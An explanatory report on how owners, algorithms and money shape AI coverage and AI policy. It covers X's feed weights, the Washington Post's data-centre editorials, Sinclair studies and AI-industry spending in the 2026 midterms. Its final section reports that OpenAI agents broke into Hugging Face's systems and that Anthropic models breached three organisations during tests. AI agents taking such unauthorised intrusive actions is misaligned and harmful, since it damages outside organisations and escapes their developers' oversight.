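Musk has warned for years that AI could end civilisation, but he is also racing to build it, so his interests don't consistently favour either alarm or reassurance about AI risk. A frightening story about OpenAI could help him, while the same story about Grok, his company's chatbot, could hurt him. A study of his influence on X should therefore count warnings about AI and also compare how posts about different companies fare.

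### How X ranks posts

X's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from strangers. X (2026) describes the process in notes published with the code. The software collects recent posts from followed accounts and searches the rest of the platform for posts that suit the user's past behaviour. It discards duplicates, old posts and anything from blocked accounts. A model based on Grok then estimates the chance that this user will like, reply to, repost or report each remaining post, among other actions. The software multiplies each chance by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

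score = sum of (weight × predicted chance of the action)

In August 2026 X released the weights as well. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as a like, according to both the blog post and a Russian news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

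The table applies these weights to two posts about an AI company's safety test, one explaining it and one accusing the company of lying. The percentages are invented.

| Action | Weight | Chance, explanation | Chance, accusation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 4% |
| Reply | 5 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | 0.02% |
| **Score** | | **0.042** | **0.093** |

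The accusation scores more than twice as high as the explanation, although users are equally likely to like either post. The software multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user doesn't follow the account, but an accusation from such an account would still rank above an explanation from one the user follows. The feed may therefore favour arguments about AI over explanations of it, regardless of which side is winning.

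The published notes contain no rule about AI risk or Musk's opinions. X claims to have removed every hand-written feature and most rules of thumb, so that the model learns from users' behaviour. But Musk's company still trains the model and sets the weights, and it can change either at any time.

Outsiders have had trouble checking what code X runs. X first published its feed code in 2023, and Musk promised to keep it current, but Social Media Today reported in January 2026 that X had never updated it. TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026) reported that Musk promised in July to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches the published code. In August, Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reported that X had also begun offering users a file that shows how the ranking system has treated their posts and account. Someone who warns about AI could use the file to look for signs that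 X was hiding their posts, but would need other people's files to tell whether X treated them differently. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes, meant to make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies, so the August weights may already be out of date.

### A seven-week experiment with the feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested whether the feed changes what people believe. In the summer of 2023, without X's cooperation, they randomly assigned active American users to either the recommended feed or a chronological one, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks. Of these users, 4,965 completed the final survey.

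About a quarter of the participants used the chronological feed before the study. The table shows what happened when users switched from the chronological feed to the recommended feed, and vice versa. Each figure is the difference between users who switched and similar users who did not.

| Outcome | Switched to recommended feed | Switched to chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritised issues important to Republicans | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
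| Thought the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacked a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four changes in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. Neither switch affected which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the recommended feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts keep appearing after they return to a chronological feed. This might also explain why an earlier experiment, run with Meta during the 2020 election, found no political effect from switching off the recommended feeds on Facebook and Instagram. Another possibility is that people who choose a chronological feed respond differently. They were slightly older and more educated than other participants.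 Adjusting for such traits didn't change the result, but the researchers could not rule out differences in personality.

The survey covered policy priorities, Trump and Ukraine, but not AI risk, so it cannot show whether X makes people more or less afraid of an AI catastrophe. A shift to the right would not show this either, because right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk only slightly more often than left-leaning ones in Allaham and colleagues' study of news coverage.

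The experiment's findings about which posts users saw may matter more for public views of AI risk. News organisations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the recommended one, while political activists' share was 22% in the chronological feed and 27% in the recommended one. If posts about AI follow the same pattern, users of the recommended feed see fewer news reports that quote both someone warning about AI and a sceptic.

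The experiment also compared two feeds under one owner, so it does not measure what Musk's ownership changed. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content in 2016, six years before Musk bought the company. X has since replaced the 2023 system with the Grok-based one, so the effects may differ in size today.

### The Washington Post's editorials on data centres

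Jeff Bezos has a simpler interest than Musk's. He founded Amazon and is its largest shareholder, and the company owns or leases hundreds of data centres and has invested heavily in Anthropic. Amazon does not own The Washington Post. Bezos bought the paper with his own money, as Wieczner (2017) explained in *How Jeff Bezos Reacts to ‘Negative’ Amazon Articles in Washington Post*, when Trump was calling it the "Amazon Washington Post".

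In early 2025, Bezos told the opinion staff to focus on "personal liberties and free markets". He then hired Adam O'Neal to run the opinion pages. A hostile review of O'Neal's first year, Common Dreams' *What's Happened to the WaPo Opinion Page Since Bezos Took the Wheel?*, complains that the pages have promoted AI and data centres and attacked wealth taxes.

In Washingtonian's *The Washington Post Loves Data Centers* (2026), Paul Farhi, who was a reporter at the Post for 35 years, wrote that he could not find an editorial or opinion column from the previous six months that opposed building data centres. The Post's editorials and guest columns argued that America needed more data centres to help the economy, compete with China and power AI, and that objectors should get out of the way.

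This line suits Amazon, but it also follows from a belief in free markets, which Bezos had openly told the pages' staff to promote, so an editor with no interest in Amazon could have written the same editorials. None of the pieces Farhi describes is about catastrophic risk. They bear on it indirectly, because companies train frontier models in data centres and would have to slow down if towns stopped approving new ones.

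The missing disclosures are easier to judge than the motive. In an editorial on 8 June 2026, the Post attacked politicians who oppose new data centres but did not tell readers that its owner had a stake in such centres. It left the same information out of guest columns in March and May and a 50-minute podcast, "Why data centers don't deserve so much hate". A spokesperson told Farhi that the Post aims to make Bezos's ownership clear in editorials that mention him or Amazon "in a meaningful way". Under that rule, an editorial that praises data centres without mentioning Amazon or Bezos needs no disclosure.

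NPR had found the problem eight months earlier, in Folkenflik (2025), in *‘Washington Post’ editorials omit a key disclosure*. Three official editorials in two weeks had supported something in which Bezos or Amazon had an interest without disclosing it, and The Daily Beast quotes NPR's conclusion that each time the paper's line "landed in sync with its owner's financial interests". Kennedy, in *The Washington Post runs three editorials failing to disclose Jeff Bezos’ conflicts*, lists the subjects:

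- President Trump's new White House ballroom, to which Amazon had donated.
- Small nuclear reactors for the military. Amazon had bought a stake in X-energy a year earlier to develop small reactors for its data centres, according to Michigan Public (2025), which carried NPR's report.
- Self-driving cars in Washington, where Amazon's company Zoox had just announced it would start operating.

A newspaper publishes dozens of editorials in two weeks, so three are not a representative sample, and NPR did not report how often the Post took positions against Amazon's interests. Bezos has written that he is "not an ideal owner" when it comes to the appearance of conflict.

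### The Post's reporting on Amazon

The Post's news reporters have treated data centres much more critically, covering their demand for water and electricity, their noise and pollution, and their effect on people who live nearby. The day before the 8 June editorial, the Post published a story about residents of a suburb of Columbus, Ohio, who were fighting an Amazon data centre. The story ran on the front page of the printed paper and disclosed Bezos's ownership.

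Farhi found the reporters' disclosures generally rigorous, and Kennedy also considers them routine, but there are exceptions. FAIR, a left-leaning group that criticises the press, found an October 2025 story about data centres and electricity bills that named Amazon and Bezos only in its photo captions. FAIR also objected that the story cited a Virginia state study in the industry's defence, although the study concluded that data centres would probably raise costs for all customers. *WaPo Goes to Bat for Data Centers*, FAIR's critique as published on Truthdig, adds a second Post story, headlined "There's a Reason Electricity Prices Are Rising. And It's Not Data Centers." A reporter could reach that conclusion honestly, since electricity prices have several causes.

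The front-page story from Ohio is strong evidence that Bezos does not stop his reporters from criticising Amazon. He openly influences the opinion pages, through the instruction he gave and the editor he chose. Readers would therefore misjudge his control of the paper if they looked only at the news or only at the editorials.

### Other media with owners in AI

The largest platforms belong to companies that build frontier models. Google owns YouTube, and Meta owns Facebook and Instagram. Far more American adults regularly get news from Facebook than from X, so a small change to Facebook's feed could matter more than a large change to X's.

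The Ellison family has the widest new media holdings. Skydance now controls CNN as well as CBS, and Oracle leads the joint venture that runs TikTok in the United States. Oracle rents computing power to OpenAI, so Larry Ellison would lose money if demand for AI collapsed. None of this proves that these owners have changed any coverage of AI.

### Licences and lawsuits

An AI company can also become a newspaper's customer by buying a licence to use articles for training models, answering users' questions, or both. Under a deal announced in 2025, OpenAI pays the Post so that ChatGPT can show the paper's articles and links when people ask about the news. News Corp's deal with OpenAI, signed in 2024, could be worth more than $250 million over five years, according to The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns. That is ten times the cash OpenAI has given newsrooms in grants.

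Other publishers have gone to court. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, arguing that the companies had copied millions of its articles without permission. The Times is still willing to license its work, and in 2025 it agreed to let Amazon use its articles for AI.

A publisher that licenses its content to an AI company may worry about whether the company will renew the deal, while one that is suing an AI company has a reason to present it as reckless. Both should disclose these interests to readers. The Times routinely mentions its lawsuit in articles about OpenAI, but Farhi found that the Post's opinion pages hardly ever mentioned the Post's deal with OpenAI, even in columns about ChatGPT. They also left out OpenAI's agreement to spend $138 billion on Amazon's cloud services, which gives Bezos an interest in the success of a company that competes with Amazon in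 AI.

Licences and lawsuits create incentives for publishers, but there is no well-known study of whether they have changed the tone of reporting. The effect would be hard to measure because licence terms are mostly secret and publishers that sue may already have been more critical of AI companies.

### How Sinclair changed local television

Economists and political scientists have measured how owners affect coverage of subjects other than AI. The best-known study is Martin and McCrain's *Local News and National Politics* (2019), which examined Sinclair Broadcast Group, a company with a conservative reputation. In September 2017 Sinclair completed its purchase of a smaller group's television stations, ten of which, in seven local markets, produced their own news. Martin and McCrain collected transcripts from 743 stations across the country, divided them into 7.4 million segments of two and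 a half minutes, and used software to sort the segments by topic.

They then compared the ten stations with rivals in the same markets, before and after the sale. After September, the rivals spent 1.3 percentage points less of their airtime on national politics, while Sinclair's new stations spent 1.7 points more. The estimated effect of the purchase is:

1.7 − (−1.3) = 3.0 percentage points

That is about a quarter of the average station's coverage of national politics. Much of the time came from coverage of local politics, which fell by about 1.5 points relative to the rivals.

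Martin and McCrain measured each station's political slant on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), based on its use of phrases that Republican or Democratic members of Congress used especially often. After September, the rivals moved left by 0.021 and Sinclair's stations moved right by only 0.002, so someone who watched only Sinclair's stations would have seen almost no change. The difference of 0.023 is about as large as the typical difference between one local station and another, though it looks tiny on a scale made for politicians.

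Viewer demand does not seem to explain these changes. The new Sinclair stations lost about 600 households per programme compared with their rivals. That fall is too small to distinguish from chance, but the data rule out a gain of more than about 700. Sinclair's reasons may have been partly financial, since it can save money by showing the same national story on every station it owns. Its stations also increased their coverage of Trump's scandals, which a purely partisan owner would have avoided.

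*Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024), a larger study, examined 216 station purchases by three companies and found that the effects differed by owner. Coverage of local events and politicians fell by about 10% after Sinclair bought a station and rose by about as much after Nexstar did. Purchases by Gray had no clear effect. Sinclair's record is therefore no basis for predicting what Bezos, Ellison or Musk will do.

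Audiences barely reacted when any of the three buyers took over stations, so an owner who changes the news may lose few viewers. The purchases also had no detectable effect on how much people knew about their members of Congress, though most people in each area could still watch a station that had not changed hands. Other research that Martin and colleagues review links Sinclair's expansion to shifts in political attitudes and presidential votes.

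### The same test for AI coverage

Skydance's purchases of CBS and CNN suit this method best because both came after AI had become a major news subject. Researchers could compare the two networks' AI stories with those of NBC and ABC over the same months. Bezos bought the Post nine years before ChatGPT appeared and Musk bought Twitter a month before, so neither purchase has a useful "before" period. The Post's opinion pages changed direction in early 2025, which gives researchers another date they could use.

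The researchers would need a scale for AI like the one Martin and McCrain built from speeches in Congress. They could use phrases from AI companies' submissions to lawmakers for one end and phrases from groups that want stricter rules for the other. Software might misread terms that both sides use, such as "AI safety", so people would have to check a sample by hand, as Martin and McCrain's assistants did with 10,000 segments.

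A newspaper that likes business in general may look as if it is favouring its owner. Comparing the owner's company with a competitor helps to separate the two:

(Post on Amazon − Post on Google) − (other papers on Amazon − other papers on Google)

Suppose researchers rated editorials about each company's data centres from −10 (hostile) to +10 (friendly). In this invented example, the Post averages +4 for Amazon and +3 for Google, and the other papers average −1 for both. The Post is five points friendlier than the other papers to Amazon and four points friendlier to Google, so only the one-point difference would be special treatment for Amazon. The same calculation for OpenAI and Google, before and after each publisher's deal with OpenAI, could show whether licences affect tone. Because publishers signed at different times, one unusual month of AI news would be less likely to distort the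 result.

Researchers could repeat Gauthier and colleagues' experiment on X, adding questions about AI risk and how much it matters to people's votes. They would need to recruit more people who already use the chronological feed, since only 1,206 of the 4,965 participants did and only their opinions changed. Some of the original participants also installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Researchers could use it to count warnings about Grok and warnings about ChatGPT, and see whether the recommended feed promotes one more than the other.

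## Political money and paid influencers in the 2026 US midterms

Before the November 2026 midterms, people with a stake in AI policy paid for television advertisements, mail and posts by online creators. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to political groups linked to the industry. Much of the money went to two networks, Leading the Future, which wanted light national rules for AI, and Public First, which wanted stricter ones.

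### Who paid for Leading the Future

Leading the Future is a super PAC that launched in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but must name their donors and may not coordinate their spending with candidates. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), filed with the Federal Election Commission (FEC), lists $50.3 million in receipts by the end of 2025. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each through Andreessen Horowitz, which had already used its own podcast to oppose SB 1047. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna also gave $12.5 million each. The AI search company Perplexity gave $100,000, and the rest was bank interest.

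Andreessen and Horowitz each gave another $12.5 million in February 2026. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a tracker of election money, lists $80.8 million in receipts for the whole network by late November, so these four people supplied about 93% of the money.

OpenAI has said that it gave nothing, and the 2025 filing lists no gift from the company. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* describes the Brockmans as giving in a personal capacity. However, Chris Lehane, the OpenAI executive who oversees TBPN, helped to found the super PAC, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

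In October 2025, Leading the Future gave $500,000 to Build American AI, a dark-money group (a nonprofit that can campaign on issues without naming its donors). In December, it gave $5 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* lists the same $5 million payments again in February.

The network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, two and a half times the receipts in the super PAC's filing. That total covered affiliated groups and may have included gifts to Build American AI that outsiders cannot see. It probably also included unpaid promises, since Fox News called it "commitments". At least one promise fell through. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second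 $25 million.

Leading the Future's spending is also hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept, reports that Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke the FEC's disclosure rules. Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

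Build American AI spent some of its money on making its cause look popular. It promoted a list of more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters, but Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that it had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on Google and Meta advertisements to collect names, or about $1 per name. One advertisement included the line "Congress must act now", but in its template letter the group asked legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations", so some people may have signed up believing they were asking for regulation. The advertisements cost at least as much as the only gift on record, so the group must have paid for anything else it did by March with later transfers or money from donors it has not named.

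### The offer of $5,000 a video

In May 2026 Taylor Lorenz reported in her WIRED article, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*, that Build American AI was also hiring creators. She learned of the campaign when SM4, the marketing agency running it, invited her to join, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar approaches. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), a press release from the Tech Oversight Project, which opposes the network, reprints long passages from the article.

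Agencies offered creators deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. An SM4 employee said the client wanted creators to talk about "why beating China is so important". In the sample script, a parent has "just learned" that China is trying to overtake the United States in AI, and fears that it could collect the family's personal data and take American jobs. The script ends with the parent cheering for "Team USA".

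The campaign first sought women who post about family and lifestyle and have left-leaning audiences. According to its briefing document, it then sought left-leaning political commentators, business and technology figures, and men who post about lifestyle. Many people in these audiences would probably distrust the same message from a venture capitalist.

Two creators posted similar messages on Instagram in April. Megan Linke, who posts about children's sport, explained how AI helped her stay organised and said it was important to keep building it in the United States. Uche Madson told her 412,000 followers that investing in American AI would create jobs. Both labelled their posts as advertisements, but neither named Build American AI.

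The next table traces the money as far as anyone has documented it.

| From | To | Known amount | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen, Horowitz, the Brockmans and Perplexity | Leading the Future | $50.1 million in 2025 | FEC filing |
| Leading the Future | Build American AI | $500,000 in October 2025 | FEC filing |
| Any other donors | Build American AI | Unknown | The group need not name them |
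| Build American AI | SM4 | Unknown | SM4 told a reporter whom it worked for |
| Marketing agencies | Creators | Offers such as $5,000 a video | Creators who received offers |

The evidence that the agency made the offer is strong, because a reporter received it. There is much less evidence on how many creators accepted, how many people watched, or whether anyone changed their mind. $500,000 would buy at most 100 videos at $5,000 each.

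The script presents AI as a race in which the danger is China winning. It doesn't deny that AI could cause a catastrophe, but a viewer who accepts the race framing has a reason to oppose a pause even if they think AI is dangerous. The words "just learned" are misleading in a different way, because they present a client's message as the speaker's own discovery. Naming the sponsor would help with that only if viewers noticed the name.

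### What the law requires

US law requires more disclosure from groups that ask for votes than from groups that talk about issues. If a super PAC pays for an advertisement urging people to vote for or against a candidate, it must report the spending to the FEC and state in the advertisement who paid. Online, the requirement to state who paid covers messages that somebody pays to place on another person's website or app. The FEC has not extended it to require creators to label political posts on their own accounts.

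The "Team USA" script names no candidate, so a nonprofit can pay for it as an issue message without disclosing its donors to the FEC. A separate rule applies to advertisements that merely mention a candidate shortly before an election, but only to those on broadcast, cable and satellite.

The Federal Trade Commission expects people who endorse products to disclose that a company is paying them. Its rules are for commercial advertising, and a video about competition with China isn't obviously selling anything. Platforms also have their own rules, and TikTok's ban paid political content, including creators' sponsored posts, but TikTok would have to decide whether a video about China and AI was political.

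Linke and Madson may therefore have met or exceeded the legal requirements. Their followers could tell that someone had paid, but couldn't find out that the money came from a group linked to AI investors.

### Tracked links on X

Philip Dowdell concluded in *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (Model Republic, November 2026) that more than 80 influencers on X had "likely" received money to promote articles, most of which were favourable to the AI industry. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, which campaigns against AI companies.

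Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Some attacked Anthropic and OpenAI as "woke", and others defended the sale of Nvidia's chips to China. Only three of the promoted articles urged caution about AI.

Dowdell inferred the payments from the links in the posts. The shortened links usually took readers through an address at mycreator.studio, which recorded a code for the creator and the campaign, and then to the article. He tied this address to Urban Legend, a right-wing influencer marketing firm, because links on another domain that WIRED had traced to the firm in 2022 passed through the same address, and because many of the links ended at pages whose web addresses named "urban_legend" as the source of the visitor.

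Under its 2023 terms, Urban Legend promised to pay creators for "conversions", such as clicks, sign-ups or donations. One influencer who had shared more than a hundred of the firm's links also invited followers to become paid influencers through it. Urban Legend declined to comment.

These links very likely belonged to Urban Legend, since two independent clues lead to it. Most of the influencers also likely stood to earn money, because few people would otherwise use a link with a personal tracking code. But Dowdell had no invoices or bank records. An influencer whose followers did not click may have earned nothing, and the terms may have changed since 2023.

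There is much less evidence about who hired Urban Legend. One post was labelled as an advertisement and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a dark-money group linked to David Sacks, the *All-In* host who advised President Trump on AI. Several campaigns served Nvidia's interests, but a supporter of the administration's chip policy could have paid for them.

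The tracked links are still better evidence than Model Republic had in an earlier case, which the Daily Caller News Foundation described. In that case, influencers attacked a chip export bill in nearly identical words, and two of them made the same unusual typo in its name. They probably copied from a common text, but that doesn't show they were paid, because people also copy from allies for free.

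Nobody seems to have searched as thoroughly for creators paid by groups that want stricter rules, and the Midas Project has little reason to. The industry's opponents also pay for online content, such as donor-funded YouTube channels that warn of AI catastrophe.

### Public First and Anthropic's $40 million

Two former members of Congress launched Public First Action in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. Like Build American AI, it is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. It supports super PACs, which do have to name theirs. By the end of June 2026, the group said it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

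Anthropic gave the group $20 million in February, citing misuse of AI and systems that act outside their users' control in its announcement (2026). It gave another $20 million in July and said that both donations were for public education and policy work and could not be used to influence an election (Anthropic, 2026). The donations could still free the group's other money for elections. Hindustan Times' *Why Anthropic doubled its AI policy funding to $40 million* also lists direct donations to the election effort of $1 million from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and $2.15 million from employees in one quarter.

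The rules Anthropic had asked for would apply to its own models, but they might still serve its interests, because they would also bind OpenAI and could cost newer competitors more than they cost a company that already tests its models heavily. Anthropic disclosed its gifts, so voters can more easily take this interest into account. Public First Action has not named everyone who supplied the rest of its $80 million.

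Public First Action's publicity could also mislead. Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, pointed out that the group described its work as a fight against "Big Tech" when its only disclosed donor was a company worth $380 billion.

Leading the Future often avoided mentioning AI in its advertising. The Los Angeles Times article *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the group planned advertisements about economic opportunity and immigration, copying a strategy that had worked for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. An advertisement about immigration may help elect someone who opposes AI regulation, but it is unlikely to change what viewers think about AI.

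### Alex Bores and the New York primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written the state's law on frontier AI and was running in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. By February, a pro-industry super PAC had spent $1.1 million on advertisements and messages against him, and Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to support him, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026).

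*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) puts the networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million by the June primary, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all primaries. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives slightly higher figures, with $15 million from Public First and $8 million from Leading the Future. By either count, the side that spent more lost when Micah Lasher won the nomination.

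If money had decided the race, Bores should have won, unless attacks work much better than praise or the early advertisements mattered most. Voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI.

The industry also gained little on policy. Hashim and Irwin report that Lasher later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Other politicians may still have seen Bores's defeat as a warning, although Bores said the spending had helped "to elevate the issue of AI". Public First Action raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, which its organisers attributed to a backlash against attacks on candidates who wanted regulation.

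Leading the Future also faced opposition from Guardrails Alliance, a newer committee that wants stricter rules. According to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, Guardrails Alliance spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat in California, and Aaron Flint, a Republican in Montana. Both men lost. Leading the Future's Republican arm had supported Flint.

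### The November results

Democrats won control of Congress. In *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) reported that anger over data centres had helped Democrats in important races and that pro-industry super PACs had struggled to get their candidates elected despite their spending. Yet most candidates backed by Leading the Future won.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
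| What it wants | Light national rules that override state laws | Stricter AI rules |
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million; the Brockmans, $25 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections |
| Nonprofit that need not name donors | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

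The spending and results in the table come from NDTV Profit. Citation Needed gives a lower figure for Leading the Future, $37.3 million, because it counts only spending for or against particular candidates that appears in federal filings. NDTV Profit's total may also cover state races and running costs.

The winning candidates backed by Public First included Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, who helped write Colorado's AI law. Leading the Future's worst loss was in South Carolina, where it and a linked committee backed Darline Graham, a Republican candidate for the Senate. Donald Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024. The two groups spent an estimated $4.1 million to $5.2 million on her.

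Graham lost during a national swing to the Democrats, so her defeat doesn't prove that AI money hurt her. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler's *Dems made Big Tech a foil* describes other Democrats who won where Republicans usually win. It also notes that both AI networks had largely stopped supporting candidates directly by the general election. Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

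Leading the Future's 41 wins are equally weak evidence that its advertising worked, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of its 48 candidates each had a 95% chance of winning without any help, and the other eight had a 50% chance:

(40 × 0.95) + (8 × 0.50) = 42 expected wins

In that case, it could have expected about the same result without spending anything. Public First's lower success rate might likewise mean only that it chose harder races.

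The effect of advertisements is also hard to isolate in primaries. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that Leading the Future pointed to its successes in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, then announced support for three more Republicans, two of whom Trump had already endorsed. Trump's endorsement is a strong cue to Republican primary voters, so a win by either of those two candidates would be little evidence that the advertisements worked.

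### How much advertisements and creators persuade

Experiments that randomly assign who sees an advertisement avoid the problem of groups choosing to back likely winners. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) pooled 59 experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential campaign, with about 34,000 participants. Seeing an advertisement changed ratings of a candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale, or just over 1% of the scale's range; the extinction headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested had effects of 3–7%. The share of participants intending to vote for the advertised candidate changed by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero.

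The effects were similarly small for attacks and positive messages, and for primaries and the general election. But almost everyone already had an opinion of Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. Few voters know much about House primary candidates, and they can't use party labels to choose between them, so advertisements may have larger effects there. Kalla and Broockman's 2018 review of 49 field experiments on campaign contact supports this. Its best estimate of the effect on votes in general elections was zero, but some campaigns had persuaded voters in primaries and ballot measure elections.

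Leading the Future seems to have reasoned the same way. UA.News reports that the group focused on primaries because it thought money did more there to make candidates known and influence their approach to AI.

As a rough estimate from the 2016 numbers, an advertisement that shifts 0.7% of voters would gain about 700 votes if all 100,000 voters in a primary saw it. Citation Needed records $8.2 million spent against Bores, which would come to about $11,700 per vote. Months of repeated advertisements about a little-known candidate could well have a larger effect, but it would have to be many times larger for the price to look reasonable.

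Creators may be more persuasive than advertisements if people follow them for long enough. Chmel, Kim, Marshall and colleagues, in *Can Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics?* (2025), ran a field experiment during the 2024 election. They encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators from August to December, and paid some participants for doing well in quizzes about the content. The payments raised participants' total social media use by 10%. Paid participants adopted more liberal policy positions, whether the creators they followed were political or mostly apolitical. The researchers judged these effects to be larger than those of traditional campaign outreach.

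Creators who rarely discussed politics had more effect per political video, and participants found them more trustworthy. This suggests Build American AI had good reason to approach people who post about families. But participants in the experiment had a financial incentive to watch several creators for months, while SM4 offered to pay for single videos. Followers may also trust a creator less once they see an advertising label. A fair test would randomly assign people to see the China message with no label, with the word "advertisement", or with the sponsor's name, and ask their views on AI regulation a few weeks later.

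### What the donors got from the winners

Donors may hope to influence candidates as well as voters. Leading the Future has had mixed results with this. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he came out in favour of state AI regulations that its funders opposed. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was among its main beneficiaries, wants "federal guardrails". It also spent $200,000 on Nathaniel Moran, a co-sponsor of the AI Kill Switch Act.

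Jimmy Panetta of California, who received nearly $600,000 in support, spoke of preserving innovation and competitiveness, which is close to the network's position. He may have held that view before he received the support. To tell whether the support influenced him, researchers would need to compare his votes and amendments with those of similar members who received none.

The industry has an easier task than Public First because blocking a law takes fewer votes than passing one. Jesse Hunt, Leading the Future's spokesman, said after the election, "AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate."

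## The AI break-ins and warnings of 2026 and the polls that followed

While both political networks were buying midterm advertisements, voters were also hearing news about dangerous AI. Between July and October 2026, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, employees and chief executives of AI companies warned that the technology could kill everyone, and President Trump called such warnings a hoax. At least seven national polls on AI appeared between mid-September and the election. Most of their questions were new, so the polls are better evidence of what Americans thought that autumn than of whether their views had changed.

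### From the break-in to the White House accord

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, in the incident that TBPN's hosts discussed on air. Neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face knew at first what had happened, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests, according to Anadolu Agency. On 26 August, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

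In early September the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly quit, warning that AI could wipe out humanity. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of that happening within the next decade at more than 10%. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate. Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

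Politicians responded within days, and their responses didn't follow party lines. On 15 September the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a Washington forum called "The Pro-Human Assembly", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders had also proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. TRT Haber's Turkish-language article *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* reported that Trump claimed a sick conspiracy was behind talk of AI getting out of control, and argued that slowing down would help China. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House.

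### How many people noticed

No one seems to have counted the news stories from these months, so the best available measure is surveys of how many people followed the news. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times reported, 69% of Americans said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some of them probably exaggerated, since few people like to admit missing a big story. Still, the figure suggests that the executives' warnings reached far more people than any book, film or podcast about AI risk.

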